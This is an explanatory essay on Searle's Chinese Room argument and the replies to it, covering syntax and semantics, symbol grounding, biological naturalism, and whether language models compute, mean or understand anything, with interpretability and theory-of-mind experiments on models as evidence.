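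A person with unlimited time and paper could use either a giant table or a compact program, so Turing completeness doesn't distinguish between them. If understanding depends on how compactly or quickly a system does its work, knowing what the system can compute isn't enough to tell whether it understands.

The man's 14 million pages contain the same program as the computer's memory, and he carries out the same 14 billion operations per word-piece. Complexity theory measures efficiency in steps, not seconds, so by that measure he is exactly as efficient as the chip. A critic who thinks that compactness produces understanding must therefore accept that the slow room understands too. To say that the computer understands Chinese and the room doesn't, a critic has to argue that speed matters.

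## Can following rules for symbols produce meaning?

Searle also had a more general argument against strong AI, which is about programs and meaning rather than about a man in a room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set it out in 1984. He repeated it in 1990 and called its premises "axioms". In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
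3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither the same as minds nor enough to produce them.

Searle emphasises that a program's symbols can stand for whatever the programmer or user likes, as with the table that adds or subtracts one depending on how someone reads its Ks and Vs. His second axiom is a reminder that thoughts are about things.

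### What supports the third axiom?

Most of the dispute is about the third axiom. Searle defended it in the same article by writing both that the Chinese Room had demonstrated it and that it was, at one level, "true by definition".

A definition can show that syntax and semantics are different things, but not that syntax is never enough to produce semantics. For example, the positions of the dots in a printed picture are different from the picture's symmetry, yet putting all the dots in the right positions is enough to make the picture symmetrical.

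The claim that syntax is never enough for semantics, Searle's third axiom, therefore has to rest on the Chinese Room thought experiment. Bishop reports in *Dancing with Pixies* that in 1994 Searle described the thought experiment as an attempt to prove this axiom. But the man's ignorance of Chinese shows only that *he* gets no semantics from the syntax. Critics who think that the whole system or a simulated speaker might understand Chinese can reject the axiom for the same reason they reject the original argument.

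In 1990 Searle extended the story. The man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which semantics the system is "giving off" now. He answered that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

This would be harder than he suggests. Anyone can swap the labels on a three-line table, but a code for reading a long Chinese conversation as chess would have to turn it into a series of legal moves, whatever the people outside asked next. Most of the chess would come from whoever made up the code, as with treating digestion as a conversation. Even if the symbols had only one natural reading, that wouldn't prove that they meant anything to the system itself.

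Rapaport (2017) challenges the axiom directly in *Semantics as Syntax*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that understanding is a special kind of syntax in which symbols for words link to symbols for concepts. For instance, a computer's symbol for "kiwi" might get its meaning from links to its symbols for "bird" and "flightless".

Harnad objects that trying to get meaning from rules for symbols is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more characters. The comparison is persuasive if meaning has to come from outside the dictionary. Rapaport thinks meaning consists of the links between symbols, so he wouldn't agree that anything is missing.

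### What happens when a program runs

Other critics reject the first axiom, at least for programs that are running, because a program running on a machine makes things happen. The philosopher Margaret Boden took this line in her reply to Searle, *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988). She rejects his claim that computational theories are purely formal and so can't explain the mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden argued that the "inherent procedural consequences" of a program give it "a toehold in semantics". She meant a causal kind of meaning, which is different from the link between a word and the thing it refers to. For example, the instruction "move one square left" reliably makes a machine move one square left.

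Chalmers made a related point with a parody of Searle's argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not enough for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

A recipe isn't crumbly, but a cake made by following it can be. Similarly, a program might be purely syntactic while the machine that runs it is not.

Searle could reply that a baker also needs flour and butter. Following the same steps with sand wouldn't produce a cake, and Searle always said that a mind needs the right ingredients too. The parody shows that "programs are syntactic" doesn't imply "running a program produces only syntax". It doesn't show whether minds depend on their ingredients, as cakes do, or could be made of anything, as chess pieces can.

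Boden's toehold is also very small. An instruction that means "move left" is a long way from a symbol that means "hamburger".

Melnyk, in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, objects that the argument from syntax works only on one account of what a program is. He proposes another account and argues that Searle gives no good reason to prefer the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that computers don't actually handle syntax, because their transistors change state and people choose to describe the changes as operations on 0s and 1s. A toaster could also be described as rewriting 0s as 1s, if light bread stands for 0 and dark bread for 1, but nobody asks how syntax produces toast. On this view, AI researchers have to get meaning from causes and effects, not from syntax.

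### Could a wall run a word processor?

In the 1990s, Searle used a similar observation against his critics. He argued that if a machine's voltages are 0s and 1s only because people describe them that way, then nothing is a computer except in relation to someone who interprets it as one. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he distinguished this issue from the question of whether the mind is a program, which he thought the Chinese Room had already settled.

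Searle's best-known example was the wall of a room. He argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. Minds exist whether or not anyone interprets them, so he concluded that they can't consist of computation, which depends on an interpreter. He called this obvious and admitted, "I should have seen it ten years ago" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

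The table that adds one to a binary number shows how such a match might work. When a person applies it to eleven, the tape reads 1011, then 1010, 1000 and 1100. Someone could record the exact arrangement of a wall's molecules at four successive moments and label the arrangements with those four strings in order, so that under those labels the wall has added one to eleven.

Chalmers, Block and Haugeland replied that a system implements a program only if it would also have handled other inputs correctly, so matching one run isn't enough. A person following the table meets this condition, because they would have written 1000 if the tape had held 111. The wall doesn't meet it, because nothing anyone does to the wall corresponds to putting 111 on the tape, so we can't tell from the labels what the wall would have done in that case.

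Under this reply, whether a system is running a program depends on how it would behave, so Searle was wrong to think anything can count as running WordStar. But the reply concerns only the marks and the order in which they change. Whether the person is adding or subtracting still depends on how someone reads the marks, unless something else gives them meaning.

### Giving the computer a body

In the *robot reply*, AI researchers at Yale suggested to Searle that contact with the world could produce meaning. They proposed putting the computer in a robot that had a television camera and could walk, hammer nails, eat and drink. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, eaten or heard about hamburgers, and perhaps a robot could learn this in a similar way.

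Contact with the world can limit what symbols can reasonably be taken to mean. Suppose a bell rings whenever someone enters a hall, and a clerk then applies the increment table once. After eleven people have come in, the tape holds 1011, and the next arrival changes it to 1100. It would now be perverse to read the marks as chess moves, because people coming through the door cause them to change.

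Contact with the world rules out many readings of the clerk's tape, but it still leaves two that are both true. If the hall has 15 seats, 1011 can be read as the eleven people present or, with the 0s and 1s swapped, as 0100, the four free seats. After the next arrival, the swapped reading is 0011, or three.

The clerk would make the same marks if the bell rang at random, so two systems can carry out the same computation even though only one of them is keeping track of people. Turing completeness doesn't depend on where the symbols come from. The man in the room can compute everything that a robot's computer computes, but this doesn't give his symbols the robot's connections to hamburgers.

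Searle responded to the robot reply by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms and legs. He doesn't know this, so the camera only gives him more squiggles to process. Searle concluded that the man learns no meanings and that the robot has no thoughts about anything.

The man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which people ask the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "My old friend Shakey", while the man, if phoned and asked in English, would mention the same four walls. If the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while the man was busy with his notebooks, he wouldn't be guilty. The robot's answers show that we can't learn whether it understands anything by asking the man, though they don't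 prove that it does.

In 1980, Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program wasn't enough for having beliefs. He thought that adding the right causal connections with the world could be enough, but that a connection running through a man in a robot's head wasn't the right kind. In his view, Searle had found one connection that didn't work and concluded that none would. Fodor left open which connections would work.

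He was right about Searle's inference, but it isn't obvious that the man's involvement stops the robot's symbols from being about things in the world. A telegraph clerk can relay news of an earthquake in a code he can't read, and the message is still about the earthquake. Likewise, if the man handles the camera's signals correctly, hamburgers still cause the robot's "hamburger" symbols.

Several philosophers think a system's state is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection to the presence of kiwis, just as a photograph of Turing is about Turing even if someone takes him for another man. Fred Dretske added that the state must have the right history, such as evolution or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because it is people who use them to add. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his theory seems to allow a machine to acquire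 real beliefs by learning. Searle rejected such theories because he thought meaning was subjective and connected with consciousness.

Harnad used the term *symbol grounding* for the problem of connecting symbols to things without relying on a person to interpret the symbols. He believes that a mind's symbols must be based on the ability to sense things and act on them. He also doubts that a system without these abilities could pass even a written Turing test.

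By Harnad's standard, the man in the robot is also a poor test, because he doesn't do everything the system does, such as turning light into signals or lifting the robot's arm. But in 2012 Harnad argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding something.

### A program that copies a brain

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed the *brain simulator reply*. They imagined a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who reads a story and answers questions about it. They asked how the speaker could understand Chinese and the program not, if the program does at every synapse what the speaker's brain does.

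Searle found this a strange proposal for supporters of strong AI, who had claimed that people could understand the mind as a program without studying the brain. His main reply was the story of the man and the water pipes. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. For anyone who disagreed, he added that the man could carry out all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

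The man's ignorance of Chinese matters less here than in the original story, because he only turns the valves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example depends mostly on people's belief that waterworks can't understand anything.

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) appealed to a similar belief in his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

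A visitor walking through an enlarged brain would also see no thoughts, only neurons releasing chemicals. Leibniz could accept this because he didn't believe that any machine made of parts could perceive. But Searle thought that brains produce understanding, so he had to accept that something can understand Chinese even though nobody could tell this from looking at its parts. The pipes may still understand nothing, but their appearance is poor evidence for that.

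### Replacing a brain cell by cell

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Searle in 1980 by imagining that chips gradually replace a person's brain cells. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old cell did, so the person goes on talking as before. But Pylyshyn suggested that, on a view like Searle's, the person would eventually "stop meaning anything by it", and the words would be only noises from the circuits.

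Chalmers developed the idea of replacing brain cells with artificial equivalents into an argument about consciousness. Replacing a single cell would presumably make no difference. If replacing all of them destroyed consciousness, it would have to disappear suddenly with one particular cell or fade over many, while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

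In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, a patient called Otto (not the man with the notebook) has a disease that disables his neurons one after another. Surgeons install artificial neurons beside them, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room. When a light goes on, he follows his program and works the right valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals.

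Neurons can fire within thousandths of a second, so Searle would have to be superhumanly quick to keep up. But if he were, Otto would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to say when Otto would stop understanding his own language. Searle, meanwhile, would not understand what Otto was saying.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is not convinced by such stories. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) cites Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, it would change as those cells disappeared. The person might not notice, because experience can change without our being aware of the change.

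Seth also reports doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical signal that passes freely through cell membranes. Artificial neurons would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside them, so their signaling is hard to separate from what they do to stay alive.

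Seth thinks we can't learn much about our world by imagining a replacement that the laws of nature may not allow. That worry is reasonable, but it is also a reason to be wary of a story about a man who runs a whole conversation program by hand.

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it supports strong AI less than it seems to, because Otto still has his eyes, his ears and a lifetime's experience of hamburgers. A critic who thinks meaning comes from contact with the world could agree that Otto still understands his language but deny that the room understands Chinese.

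### Rainstorms and calculators

Searle thought that people who expect a simulated brain to understand things have confused simulation with *duplication*, which means producing another real example of the thing. He pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. In 1990 he added that nobody can run a car on a simulation of burning petrol or digest a pizza with a program that simulates digestion.

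A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers examples on the other side. A simulated calculator really adds and multiplies, and an emulated Atari really lets people play its games. The difference is easy to see when a person does the simulating on paper:

| What the person simulates | What ends up on the paper | Did it really happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | Rainfall figures | No, the paper is dry |
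| A stomach digesting a pizza | Amounts of sugar and fat | No, the pizza is still whole |
| A calculator multiplying 23 by 47 | 1,081 | Yes |
| A chess computer choosing a move | A move | Yes, and someone can play it on a board |

Chalmers explains such differences with the idea of an *organisational invariant*, a property that depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another. Multiplying is such a property and wetness isn't, so a simulation that preserves the original's organisation will duplicate the multiplying but not the wetness.

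A simulated calculator does everything that an ordinary calculator does, so a simulation can sometimes be the real thing. This holds even if neither calculator understands arithmetic, as Searle could say. In 1980 he wrote that a computer that answers "4" to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4.

Like a calculator's answers, the Chinese Room's answers are real ones. They are Chinese sentences from which a reader can learn whether the customer in a story ate his hamburger. Whether producing them also involves real understanding depends on whether understanding is an organisational invariant, meaning a property shared by all systems with the same functional organisation.

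Seth similarly argues that we could be sure a simulated brain was conscious only if we already knew that computation was enough for consciousness. Some people object that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that this assumes a simulated person could feel anything at all.

### Searle's biological naturalism

Searle called his view of the mind *biological naturalism*. He thought that brain processes cause conscious states, and that these states are themselves features of the brain. For example, he wrote that a chemical called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and that this causes some kinds of thirst.

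In 1990 Searle added a fourth axiom, "Brains cause minds". He inferred from this that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, though it need not be alive.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, accuses Searle of being ambiguous when he says that a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's. This could mean only that the machine needs whatever powers are enough to produce a mind, which is trivially true, and a computer might have them. Or it could mean that the machine needs the same specific powers as a brain. That would exclude most computers, but it doesn't follow from the fact that brains cause minds. As Searle's own example of the aeroplane shows, a machine can fly without having a bird's feathers.

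Searle also thought that intentionality was likely to depend on its biochemistry, as lactation and photosynthesis do. Nobody expects to get milk or sugar by simulating those processes. Pylyshyn objected that this comparison treats intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes. Unlike milk, a thought doesn't seem to be something that can be weighed.

Boden thought that the information carried by the brain's chemistry matters psychologically, not the chemistry itself. *Robot Intentionality II*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, illustrates the importance of structure with billiards. Cubes made of the same material as the balls would ruin the game. The notes quote Searle's later claim that the brain, considered in itself, "does no information processing". He thought that observers read information into the brain, as they do computation.

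The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty, which concerns evolution. Searle says that a system could behave exactly as if it understood Chinese without understanding it. But natural selection works on behaviour, so it couldn't favour creatures that understand over creatures that only behave as if they do. It is then unclear why understanding evolved. Searle could answer that understanding may be how brains produce the behaviour. Natural selection could then have favoured the two together, even if a machine could behave in the same way without understanding.

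### Does a conscious mind have to be alive?

Seth also calls his view biological naturalism, but he goes further than Searle by arguing that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. Seth is writing about consciousness, not about understanding Chinese, and he accepts that computers can be intelligent in some ways and can play a version of chess.

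Seth's argument starts from a difference between computers and brains. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. Seth sees no such division in the brain, where electrical signals, chemistry and the growth of new connections all affect one another. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive by continually rebuilding its own parts, unlike a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

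Seth connects this to consciousness through the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the signals from its senses and correcting its mistakes. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that emotions depend on these predictions, and that a basic feeling of being alive may underlie all other experiences. He thinks his arguments make it less plausible that computation is enough for consciousness, though he says they don't disprove it.

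Seth also wrote a shorter essay on the subject, "The Mythology of Conscious AI", which describes consciousness as "more likely a property of life than of computation" (as reported in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*). The essay won the 2025 Berggruen prize for essays in English. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, praised it as a rigorous and compelling challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness.

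*Steam-engine naturalism*, a reply to Seth's article, criticises both his claim that only biological systems can be conscious and his case against artificial consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

Kleiner's objection is serious. Engineers can build machines that predict their inputs and regulate their own temperature, so Seth needs to explain why these machines wouldn't be conscious. Ordinary computers don't rebuild their own parts, but it is unclear why consciousness should depend on that. Every creature known to be conscious also has DNA, but few people think DNA is what makes it conscious.

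The Chinese Room is an odd case for a biological requirement because the man doing the computing is alive. Seth could say that the man's life doesn't belong to the simulated Chinese speaker, since a machine could run the same program. But then it isn't enough for a system to contain something alive. The living processes would have to be part of the thinking, and whether they are depends on how the system is organised as well as on what it is made of.

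## What does the argument show about language models?

The man in the room could also run a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Schank's group wrote the restaurant script for SAM, but nobody wrote the language model's rules. A training process adjusted billions of numbers until the program became good at predicting how a text continues. Searle said that he could run any formal program and still understand nothing, so it shouldn't matter to him where the rules came from.

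### Writing one word-piece by hand

A language model first cuts a text into word-pieces, called *tokens*. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The man could look these up in a list. In outline, he would then do the following:

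1. For each token, copy a long row of numbers, called a *vector*, from a second list.
2. Compare each vector with the vectors of the earlier tokens by multiplying and adding, and mix in more of those that score highly. This is *attention*, the central mechanism of the *transformer*, the type of network that nearly all language models use.
3. Put the results through more multiplication and addition, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer of the network.
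4. Use the last vector to calculate a score for every token in the list.
5. Turn the scores into probabilities, choose a token, write it at the end of the text, and start again.

For step 5, suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The man raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. He divides each result by their total and gets 67, 24 and 9 percent. He can then roll dice to get a number from 1 to 100 and write the first token for 1 to 67, the second for 68 to 91, and the third for anything higher.

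The man needs no insight to do any of this. The computer rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, so he can match its results exactly, though he would need thousands of years for each token. Many models also accept pictures and sound, but they turn these into tokens too.

The man in the room would find it even harder to guess what his work was about if he were running a language model than if he were running SAM. Anyone who could read SAM's restaurant script would learn that customers order before they eat. A language model written out on paper would be pages of nothing but numbers, plus instructions for using them that would fit in a short booklet.

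The man could also train the model by hand. He would have it predict the next token of a real Chinese text, check which token came next, and slightly adjust the model's numbers to make that token more likely. After repeating this for an enormous number of texts, he would have produced the program himself, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

Training rules out the explanation that the programmers thought of the room's good answers in advance, because a language model's programmers don't know what it will write. But people wrote the texts it learned from, so a critic can still say that all the understanding was theirs.

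### A finite machine with a growing page

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model with a limited window and no randomness is a finite automaton. Such a model is therefore like a person without paper.

Schuurmans then gave a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an external memory. A short program took an instruction from the memory and passed it to the model. The model's reply specified what to store and which instruction to fetch next. The instructions made up the table of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. For example, when the machine was in state A and reading a 0, the model had to reply that the machine should write a 0, move right and enter state B.

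There were 29 different cases, and the model, which has 540 billion parameters, got all of them right. Since the memory can grow without limit, the model and memory together are Turing-complete. The proof assumes that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so the same input always produces the same output. Getting the model to work was difficult, although a person could do the same task with a table that fits on a postcard. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if, then, else".

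The short program did part of the computation, so it was unclear how much the model contributed. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did not use such a program in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, reads the first two symbols of a long string and writes its answer at the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol. A prompt contained 2,027 rules for what to write, and the model applied every one correctly.

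Only 16 of those rules make the model write two symbols instead of one, but the proof depends on them. Under the other rules, the model adds one symbol each time the window moves past one, so the string still to be processed never gets longer. A system with only these one-symbol rules is like a person who can erase and rewrite a single sheet but can't get more paper.

This proof also assumes that the model never varies its answers, and that something keeps moving the window along a string that may be far longer than the window. Chatbots don't normally work this way. They write what comes directly after the text they have just read, rather than adding to the far end of a string. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that their method "might seem peculiar".

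Other researchers have asked what a transformer could do with the right weights, whether or not anyone has trained such a model. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that for any Turing machine, some transformer of fixed size can simulate it on inputs of any length, given a long enough context window. The window has to grow only with the amount of tape the machine uses, however many steps it takes. But the way the model encodes token positions has to change as the window grows.

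In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) didn't allow that change and reached the opposite result. They proved that no single fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its working. In very long texts, the codes for different positions start to repeat, and some attention weights become so small they round to zero.

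Unlimited precision wouldn't fully solve this. Qiao and colleagues showed that changing one earlier token in a very long text hardly affects the scores for the next token. But changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, so the model can't always score the right answer clearly above the wrong ones.

They then proved that an *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools and a memory, can be Turing-complete. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs the tools and keeps track of the work.

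Whether a language model is Turing-complete therefore depends on what counts as the model. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares many of the proofs and finds that they show Turing completeness "in some sense for some type of transformer". Some of the constructions in these proofs need far more steps than the machine they simulate. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can serve the same role as the person's paper, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calls it a "dynamic computational tape".

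| | Person with paper | Language model with memory |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the rules | the person | the network |
| What stays limited | states of mind, and squares seen at once | the network's size, and its context window |
| What can grow | the supply of paper | the written reasoning or external memory |
| What the proofs assume | no mistakes or boredom | no random choices or wrong replies |

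None of these results bears on whether a model understands anything. When Gemini applied the 2,027 rules, it was only following rules, as the man in the room does. A model's limited context window doesn't show that it lacks understanding either, since people without paper can also keep track of only so much.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a conclusion that goes beyond Searle's. They say that a model not only fails to understand its sentences, but that the sentences have no literal meaning at all. Their argument has two premises:

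1. Words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of the right kind.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still say her statement was false, so "bat" must have meant what Sita intended it to mean.

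They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and they think a speaker's intentions settle which language she is using. These intentions can be unconscious. Sita only needs a concept of the flying mammal, separate from her concept of the sports equipment, that leads her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing to how models process text. Tokens often don't match meaningful parts of words, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. A transformer could equally well process amino acids or brain scans. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it can contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

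The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Keller and Eisenmann use the same word to explain attention. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Schüle (2024) notes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If these later vectors control what the model writes, they do at least part of what Sita's two concepts do. The point about randomness also fails for a model that always chooses the highest-scoring token, as Schuurmans's did.

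Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* texts would end up with the same numbers as one trained on English, so those numbers can't determine what the words mean. This resembles the table that adds or subtracts one, depending on how someone reads its Ks and Vs.

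The argument is strongest against a model that has processed only text. If a model has also processed labelled photographs, English and English* would have to match the same words to the same pictures, and this rules out many alternative meanings. Searle would reply that the pictures are only more symbols to the man in the room, but that is a point about what the man knows, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about what the words mean.

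Some philosophers think a model can borrow its meanings from people. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that the mathematician Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Models also get their words from people who use those words meaningfully.

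Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. To borrow a name's meaning, a speaker has to intend to use the name as other people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can have this intention.

Some critics who deny that a language model means anything by its words agree that people can learn from its answers. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would automatically read it as a sentence, although the ant had said nothing. These critics call this kind of meaning "ersatz". But the ant's trail is an accident, while a model gives relevant answers to question after question. Something inside the model must explain this, whether or not it should be called "intention".

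### A library without pictures

The linguist Emily Bender proposed a thought experiment about training a program rather than running one. You are in the National Library of Thailand and know no Thai. You have unlimited time to look at the Thai books, but someone has removed every book that contains pictures or any other language. Bender thinks you could find patterns, and perhaps even learn to continue a sentence convincingly, but would never understand what the words mean.

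The man in Searle's room is given his rules, but in the library you have to discover them yourself, as a language model does in training. You might find twelve words that keep appearing in the same order and guess that they are the months. But that guess would rely on your already knowing about months, and a model starts training with no such knowledge.

The thought experiment makes it easy to believe that a person couldn't learn Thai this way, but it is less informative about what can be learned from patterns in a text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention that Anders Søgaard, who defends the view that models represent meanings, found that the vectors for words form nearly the same shape in different languages. If so, someone could in principle match Thai words to English ones by comparing the two shapes, without a dictionary.

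Bender could correctly reply that this works only for someone who already understands English, but it also means that Thai texts contain more information about the world than the visitor could notice by reading them. Whether a system that has extracted this information understands Thai depends on whether meaning can consist of links between symbols. Bender thinks it can't, and so does Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem.

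### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers encode. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this with a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with no rules and no picture of the board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its moves was illegal.

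The model could have learned which moves tend to follow which without keeping any record of the board. To find out whether it kept one, the researchers trained separate small networks, called *probes*, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. Probes used on a model that hadn't learned the game were wrong about a quarter of the time.

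A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the internal numbers to switch a disc's colour and checked which moves the model then treated as legal. These moves mostly fitted the altered board. So the model kept a record of the board and used it to choose its moves.

Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have also found internal reasoning steps in full-size language models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

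In Anthropic's experiment, one internal state functioned like a belief about where Dallas is, and changing it changed the answer as changing such a belief would. This poses a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model has no memories about places such as Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in New York, but only information about which tokens occur together.

Other experiments have found much worse internal records. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave possible turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed one percent of the streets, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. According to Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa considers a consistent model of the world evidence of understanding,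 and he still found language models' world models "lacking".

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein used evidence of this kind to ask whether ChatGPT has a mind. They reviewed the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Some require the state to carry information about the thing, and others require the right causes, structure or function. Goldstein and Levinstein argued that language models meet important conditions of each theory. Beliefs and desires also require stable tendencies to act, and they found the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

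Searle could accept all these experiments. The man in the room could copy out the row of numbers for Texas without knowing that it stood for Texas, and he could replace it with the row for California if the rules required it. The experiments show that a model meets some of the conditions functionalists set for understanding, but they can't show that those conditions are the right ones.

### The other minds reply

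In 1980, Searle also answered what he called the *other minds reply*. According to this reply, people can tell that others understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so it would be inconsistent to credit people with understanding but not a computer that behaves in the same way.

Searle answered that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that what he attributes to them couldn't be just running a program and giving the right answers, because the room does both without understanding anything.

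Critics who think the whole room might understand Chinese will not accept this answer. But Searle was right that the reply is about evidence. Understanding could be something more than behaviour even if behaviour were the only evidence anyone had, just as a fever is more than the reading on a thermometer.

When people judge whether someone else understands, they also have evidence besides behaviour, since other people have similar brains and learned to talk in similar ways. Language models learned from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model would probably write "I understand" whether or not it did. What it writes about itself is therefore weak evidence that it understands.

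Careful tests of behaviour can reveal more. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character in a story finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what the character believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed this test. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model often still answered "chocolate". It seemed to follow the story's familiar pattern rather than track what the character could see.

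The failure may also have another explanation. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag. The model may have been able to keep track of beliefs but lacked information about transparent bags. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using only the model's answers, but evidence from inside the model can help. If researchers found an internal record of what the person in the story believed, and altering it changed the model's answers, they would have good reason to think that the model was keeping track of beliefs.

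Some people think that models already do enough to count as understanding. Masley (2026) makes this claim in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, without assuming that models have felt experience. Masley uses Block's distinction between *phenomenal consciousness*, which is felt experience, and *access consciousness*, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. In Masley's view, thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and where they do, they need only access consciousness, which current models can have.

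If Masley is right, Searle's test is much less reliable because, as Harnad admitted, it works only if understanding is conscious. Masley points out that nobody minds saying that a forklift "lifts" things, although only people and animals used to do so. But Masley's view still needs its own defence, because people disagree about what understanding consists of, while everyone agrees that lifting an object just means moving it upwards.

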